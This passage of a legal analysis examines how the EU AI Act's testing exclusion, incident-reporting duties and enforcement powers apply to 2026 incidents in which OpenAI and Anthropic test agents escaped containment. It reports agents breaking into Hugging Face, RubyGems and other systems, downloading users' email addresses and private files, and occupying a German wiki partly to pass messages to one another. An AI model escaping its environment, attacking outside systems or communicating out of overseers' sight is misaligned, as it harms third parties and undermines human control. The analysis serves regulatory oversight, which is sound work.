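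OpenAI might instead argue under Article 2(6) that its prototype existed only for scientific research. Pistillo borrows two criteria from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, to distinguish scientific from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research happens on a small scale and under controlled conditions, while product-oriented research aims to develop or improve a product. Training a model to misbehave in order to study its misbehaviour would probably be scientific research, but improving the reinforcement learning used in future products would not.

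The prototype fits these criteria poorly. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and teamwork, which are useful in a commercial agent, and a test that spread to another company's servers was not under control. However, courts might not use a chemicals law to interpret the AI Act. Pistillo also notes that under the EU's data protection law, scientific research is broader and includes technological development and privately funded work.

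### Contact with real systems

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents in both companies' tests attacked real systems, which seems to fit the everyday meaning of that phrase.

The Act's definition in Article 3(57) is narrower. It covers temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A trial of recruitment software with real job applicants would fit. The Act's special rules for such trials were written for high-risk AI systems, which include some used in employment and education, rather than for models that escape from hacking tests.

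OpenAI meant its agents to stay on its own machines and did not send them to Hugging Face to gather data or check compliance. If this counted as real-world testing, a test's legal category would change whenever containment failed, which the definition does not suggest.

The argument for applying the real-world testing exception is slightly stronger against Anthropic. Its test machines had a live internet connection from the start, so Claude was never in a fully simulated environment, whatever the staff believed. But Anthropic did not intend to test Claude outside a simulation either, and "testing" normally implies some intention, so the exception probably applies to neither company.

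Gori raised a related problem about intention with Soares. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it did not want an incident, or whether regulators should assess what it did to prevent one. The second approach would be more useful here, because both companies wanted their agents to stay inside their test environments but took different precautions.

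### Effects in the EU

The unnamed official's argument depends on an impact on the EU market, and the evidence for one is stronger in OpenAI's case. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the incident also affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny. It is unclear from this how many customers were affected or how. An attack that exposed a few European users' files would affect the EU but would be harder to call an effect on the market.

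The public evidence on Anthropic is much weaker because no victim is known to be in the EU, so the Commission's case under the official's theory could depend on the company's reply. If all the victims were American, the theory would not apply to Anthropic. If even one of the 433 users whose addresses Opus 4.7 downloaded were European, the Commission would have some evidence, but hardly enough to show a significant market effect.

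Other OpenAI incidents may matter. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. Some others have no apparent link to the EU. For instance, the Medicare portal in Bot Mutiny's list belongs to Australia's health insurance scheme.

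Other EU law can still cover harm that a test causes in the EU, even if the AI Act does not apply. Article 2(8) leaves that law in force, and recital 25 repeats that research must comply with it. A company whose agent downloads Europeans' personal data during an exempt test may therefore still have to answer to a data protection authority.

### Events in July and powers from August

Both companies' agents carried out these break-ins before the AI Office's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models released after that date had to comply immediately, according to a Commission text reproduced on SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. GPT-5.6 Sol and the released Claude models all came out after that date. If the Act covered the tests, the companies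 already had duties in July, although the AI Office could not yet enforce them.

EU courts generally allow authorities to use new procedural powers to examine earlier events, so the AI Office can probably ask what happened in July. Fining a company for what it did in July would be harder, because the Act's provision on fines for model providers took effect only in August, and EU law restricts punishing conduct under rules that did not apply at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case for a fine if it could show that a failure continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company had not corrected.

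Both companies changed their practices over the summer, which makes a continuing failure harder to prove. But some of the possible breaches concern reporting, and those would have occurred later than the break-ins. Anthropic did not discover its fourth incident, a break-in in January, until August, so any duty to report it would have arisen after the AI Office gained its powers.

### When a containment failure is a serious incident

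An agent that leaves its test environment has not necessarily caused a serious incident. Article 3(49) defines one by its results. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
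- serious harm to property or the environment.

An escape that staff stop before it harms anyone meets none of these conditions. None of the incidents at either company is known to have physically hurt anyone. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, so any disruption was reversible, whether or not the platform counts as critical infrastructure.

The condition on fundamental rights seems more relevant, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. OpenAI's agents downloaded a private file from a Hugging Face user's account. Opus 4.7 took email addresses and read users' data. Either incident could qualify if EU data protection rules applied to the information and somebody breached them. The incidents might also count as serious harm to property, depending on whether the term includes data and the cost of repairing servers. Euractiv observed that the law isn't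 entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be.

Herbosch concluded in Lawfare in October that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The testing exclusion is one reason they may not be. If an agent running only on an unreleased prototype caused the same damage, its maker could argue that the exclusion removed the duty to report, however serious the harm.

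The Code of Practice adds deadlines that run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The shortest deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Its reports should cover the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the model's role and the root cause. They go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

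A break-in at another company most naturally fits the five-day category. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July and a fifteen-day deadline on 4 August. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, which gives deadlines of 29 July and 8 August. These dates assume that the Act and the Code covered the incidents. A public statement within the deadline would not have been enough, because the Code requires a report to the authorities.

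The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the German wiki but would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web. This was probably the report that Hennis thought OpenAI might not have had to file, since Hennis's article appeared on 8 September, three days after OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident. If so, Hennis's comment is not evidence that OpenAI also filed a report about Hugging Face. A company may file as a precaution, so the wiki report doesn't show that OpenAI accepts the Commission's interpretation of the Act.

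The Next Web pointed out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of the Code's categories. Soares described the RubyGems incident as an escape from testing in May for which OpenAI failed to submit a required report. However, whether OpenAI owed a report depends on the harm the incident caused and on the testing exclusion.

### What signing the Code changes

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but it is voluntary, so signing it can't make the AI Act cover an activity that Article 2 excludes. The law firm WilmerHale describes the Code as a "voluntary compliance mechanism" in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

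Where the Act does apply, signing the Code makes a company's duties easier to check. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". A company that has not signed could argue about how many days that allows, but a signatory has accepted specific deadlines. It can depart from them only if it meets its legal duty another way, and it then can't simply point to the Code to show compliance.

Signing the Code also weakens some of the companies' arguments in practice, because it committed them to evaluating models throughout the lifecycle. Pistillo notes that under the Code they are also expected to describe how they use a model to develop and evaluate other models. They can still argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased prototype, but not that managing risks during development is strange or impossible.

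Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies keep their commitments under the Code. These include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Checking this could be easier for the AI Office than a dispute over the July tests, because the office could look at what each company did afterwards with the models it was selling.

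### What no court has decided

No court has ruled on whether an escape ends the testing exclusion or whether in-house use of a model counts as placing it on the market. The threshold for a serious incident and the treatment of conduct from before August are also unsettled. The Commission's guidelines show how it intends to apply the Act, but only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation.

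A lawsuit in California is unlikely to help settle whether the AI Act covers models that are still being tested, because the court can decide whether OpenAI broke Californian law without considering the Act. Bot Mutiny reported that a legal nonprofit had sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated the state's computer crime law. (This is probably "the Hugging Face lawsuit" in Bot Mutiny's tracker.) OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

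The Commission's broad interpretation could lead to its first legal battles with the companies, according to Punto Informatico. The EU courts would normally rule only if a company challenged a Commission decision against it. OpenAI would then have to explain the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale at the time. Anthropic might have the better case for testing the exclusion itself, if its runs took place before release and none of its victims were in the EU.

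## What the Commission can do with the replies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both answered the AI Office, and the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December 2026. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), published with Reuters the same evening, credits Bloomberg, so Bloomberg's unnamed sources seem to be the only basis for this timing. The Commission had not announced a decision when Stanciuc wrote on 6 December.

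The replies should cover the break-ins themselves. On 25 November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported that the panel had contributed questions to the requests since its special meeting on 9 October. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model breached containment, including whether it affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. Virkkunen said on 9 October that both companies had already received requests, so these questions were probably a second round. That would explain why Stanciuc dates the requests to October, and it would mean that the Commission had had the answers about the incidents for a few weeks at most.

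### Requests for information (Article 91)

The Commission can send a request without suspecting a breach. Under the European Commission's *Article 91* text, it can ask for the documents the Act requires a provider to keep, or for any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

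The first letters were titled "Simple request for information". Competition law distinguishes simple requests from binding decisions, but Article 91 provides for only one kind of request. The provider "shall supply" the information, and the Act's article on fines covers failure to comply. Neither article requires the Commission to send a second request before it imposes a fine.

The Commission might still send a second letter, because a company that ignored a single letter could complain that nobody had warned it about fines for silence. Article 91 requires the letter to warn about fines for wrong answers but doesn't mention fines for silence.

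A company that needs more time can ask for it before the deadline, giving reasons. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send. If it believes the Act doesn't cover tests of unreleased models, it can argue this in its reply, but leaving out the facts for that reason would be risky.

### Evaluations of a model (Article 92)

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it receives from a request is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. An incomplete reply can therefore lead to an evaluation as well as a fine.

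Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access can include source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and the infrastructure the model runs on. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

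The provider has to give access to the model within the time limit and can be fined if it doesn't. It may object to an outside expert the Commission has appointed if it doubts the expert's independence. The Commission must consider, among other things, any contracts between the expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointing METR, which knows the incidents better than almost any other outsider but has recently had agreements with both companies.

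Some testing has started without any known use of these powers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

An evaluation could show how readily a model attacks outsiders when it gets stuck on a task, but it would be of limited use for reconstructing the summer's events. The Commission needs the companies' logs and internal messages, which it can request under Article 91, to learn why OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue on 27 June and why nobody checked whether Anthropic's test machines were online.

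### Required changes, withdrawal and recall (Article 93)

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask for three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and the provider's representative in the EU;
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it;
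- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item does not include Article 55, which sets out the safety duties of the most capable models' providers. So if the replies show that a company's test environments are still weak, the Commission would have to evaluate a model and find a serious risk before it could use this article to order better ones.

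The text does not require the Commission to evaluate a model before recalling it from the market, but without an evaluation the Commission would struggle to show that so drastic a step was necessary.

Cornelißen points out that a restriction could make certain versions or functions unavailable in the EU. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also takes back what customers already have. For a model that runs on its maker's own servers, both would largely mean switching off access from the EU. Neither would do much about a prototype that was never for sale, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

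If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that a breach appears likely at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market in the meantime. The Commission has not announced any such order against OpenAI or Anthropic. Urgency would be harder to show now that both companies have tightened their tests.

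A company threatened with a measure can offer commitments. If it does so during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases that end with promises from the company and no finding that it broke the law. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer remedies they have already announced, such as adding network barriers or checking the connections before each test.

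If the company objects to a measure, it has the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024). These include the right to know the exact grounds for the measure and, except in urgent cases, to comment before the Commission adopts it.

### The September warning

The Commission publicly raised the possibility of a recall on 11 September. Asked at its daily press briefing about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, "in extreme cases and where necessary", restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen, who quotes these remarks from the news agency AFP, notes that the Commission had not previously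 mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

Regnier had sounded milder four days earlier, when discussing the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had occupied. He said the Commission took the matter very seriously and was monitoring it closely (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). By the 11th, researchers had published details of another attack by OpenAI's agents, on RubyGems. Regnier also told reporters that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned.

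The warning listed the powers in the Act fairly accurately, but Regnier did not announce that the Commission planned a recall, and he named no model. The Commission also declined to comment on which versions were available in the EU, which anyone would need to know before a recall. Cornelißen calls a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, which seems right.

### Fines (Article 101)

The Commission can fine a provider for four kinds of conduct, listed in the European Commission's *Article 101* text:

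1. breaking the relevant rules of the Act;
2. failing to comply with a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
3. failing to carry out a measure under Article 93;
4. failing to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. OpenAI and Anthropic did not want their agents to attack anybody, but they could still be found negligent. The Commission would have to show that they took too little care, for instance by missing warnings or leaving a connection unchecked.

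The maximum fine is 3% of the company's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, which is more than €15 million, so the Commission could fine it up to €600 million. For a turnover of €400 million, 3% is only €12 million, so the maximum is €15 million. The 3% figure is the higher of the two when turnover is above €500 million. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a company can't reduce the maximum by showing that it sells little in the EU.

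These are maximums, and the actual fine could be far lower. The Commission must take into account the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also consider commitments the company has made, including those under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

The maximum fine for a wrong or incomplete answer is the same as for a breach of the safety rules. The company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for its reply alone. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for such answers, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. A small mistake that the company quickly corrected would hardly justify a fine near the maximum.

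A misleading reply might be the easiest breach to prove, because the Commission would not have to settle whether the Act covers tests, and the company would have sent the reply after the enforcement powers began on 2 August. Both companies therefore have a strong reason to disclose embarrassing details.

### What formal proceedings would add

The Commission needs to open formal proceedings only if it may want to impose a fine. The implementing regulation lets it request information, evaluate models and require measures before opening proceedings. If Bloomberg's report is correct, the Commission is therefore at least considering fines, and the replies alone are not enough to impose one.

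Once proceedings are open, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings before it can decide on a fine. The company then has at least 21 days to submit a written response of no more than 50 pages, plus annexes. It can see the Commission's file only at this stage. The company's own staff receive the documents mentioned in the findings, with secrets removed, while a small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see more.

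If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them later, for example if the company supplied misleading information or broke a binding commitment. A company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The regulation sets no deadline for ending proceedings. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. For the break-ins of July 2026, the ten-year limit would normally fall in July 2036, or later if a court case pauses the period. The Commission could therefore wait until January without losing any legal powers.

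### Whether the AI Office can use these powers

Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are sufficient. On the safety of very capable models, she said on 9 October that "we in Europe are well equipped for that," The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down so that safety research could catch up, a Commission spokesperson replied in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to Soares. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), an AFP story, also cites massive fines and possible bans as the EU's reasons for confidence.

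Most critics accept that the law grants strong powers but doubt that the AI Office has the staff to use them. Brando Benifei, the member of parliament who led the negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office can't act at once unless the Commission supports it politically and provides enough money, staff and technical knowledge.

Christoph made a similar point in May, before the incidents. The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had a larger staff and experience from years of competition cases. The AI Office has neither, and few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In July, the office's safety and compliance teams had 72 people combined, less than half that number.

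Virkkunen has conceded that some models have become so powerful that they are increasingly hard to evaluate, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), which draws on her October interview with the European Newsroom. She said proper testing takes highly qualified specialists, experience and enough time. She was talking about testing in general, but the same is true of an evaluation under Article 92.

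The Commission can fill some of this gap with outside experts. It may appoint members of its 60-person Scientific Panel to evaluate a model without an open call for candidates, and the panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show that the office already uses its members' expertise. But Commission staff still have to read the replies, write the findings and defend a fine in court against companies with very large legal budgets.

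Doubts about the Commission's willingness to act are harder to assess. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote that "information requests on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". The criticism was reasonable in September, when the Commission had done little else in public.

The Digital Services Act's rules for the largest platforms applied from August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. Christoph notes that none of the early cases under the Act led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved at about the same pace, with a smaller team and a more difficult legal question. A fine in 2027 would be quick by the standard of those cases.

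Harshvardhan Pandit, the researcher at the AI Accountability Lab, was concerned instead that companies can answer that they have fixed the problem, or that they have shut down the model and switched to another. Pandit told Soares that the more important question was which powers could prevent future incidents, and wanted regulators to spell out the measures they might require, such as restricting models' internet access until a company has solved its safety problems.

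In September the Commission said it was assessing the security improvements AI labs had recently made, Euractiv reported. Under Article 93, it could make such improvements compulsory after an evaluation, or accept them as binding commitments. Commitments would be less work for a small office at first, because the companies would propose the measures themselves. The office would still need enough technical staff to judge whether the commitments were adequate and whether the companies were keeping them.
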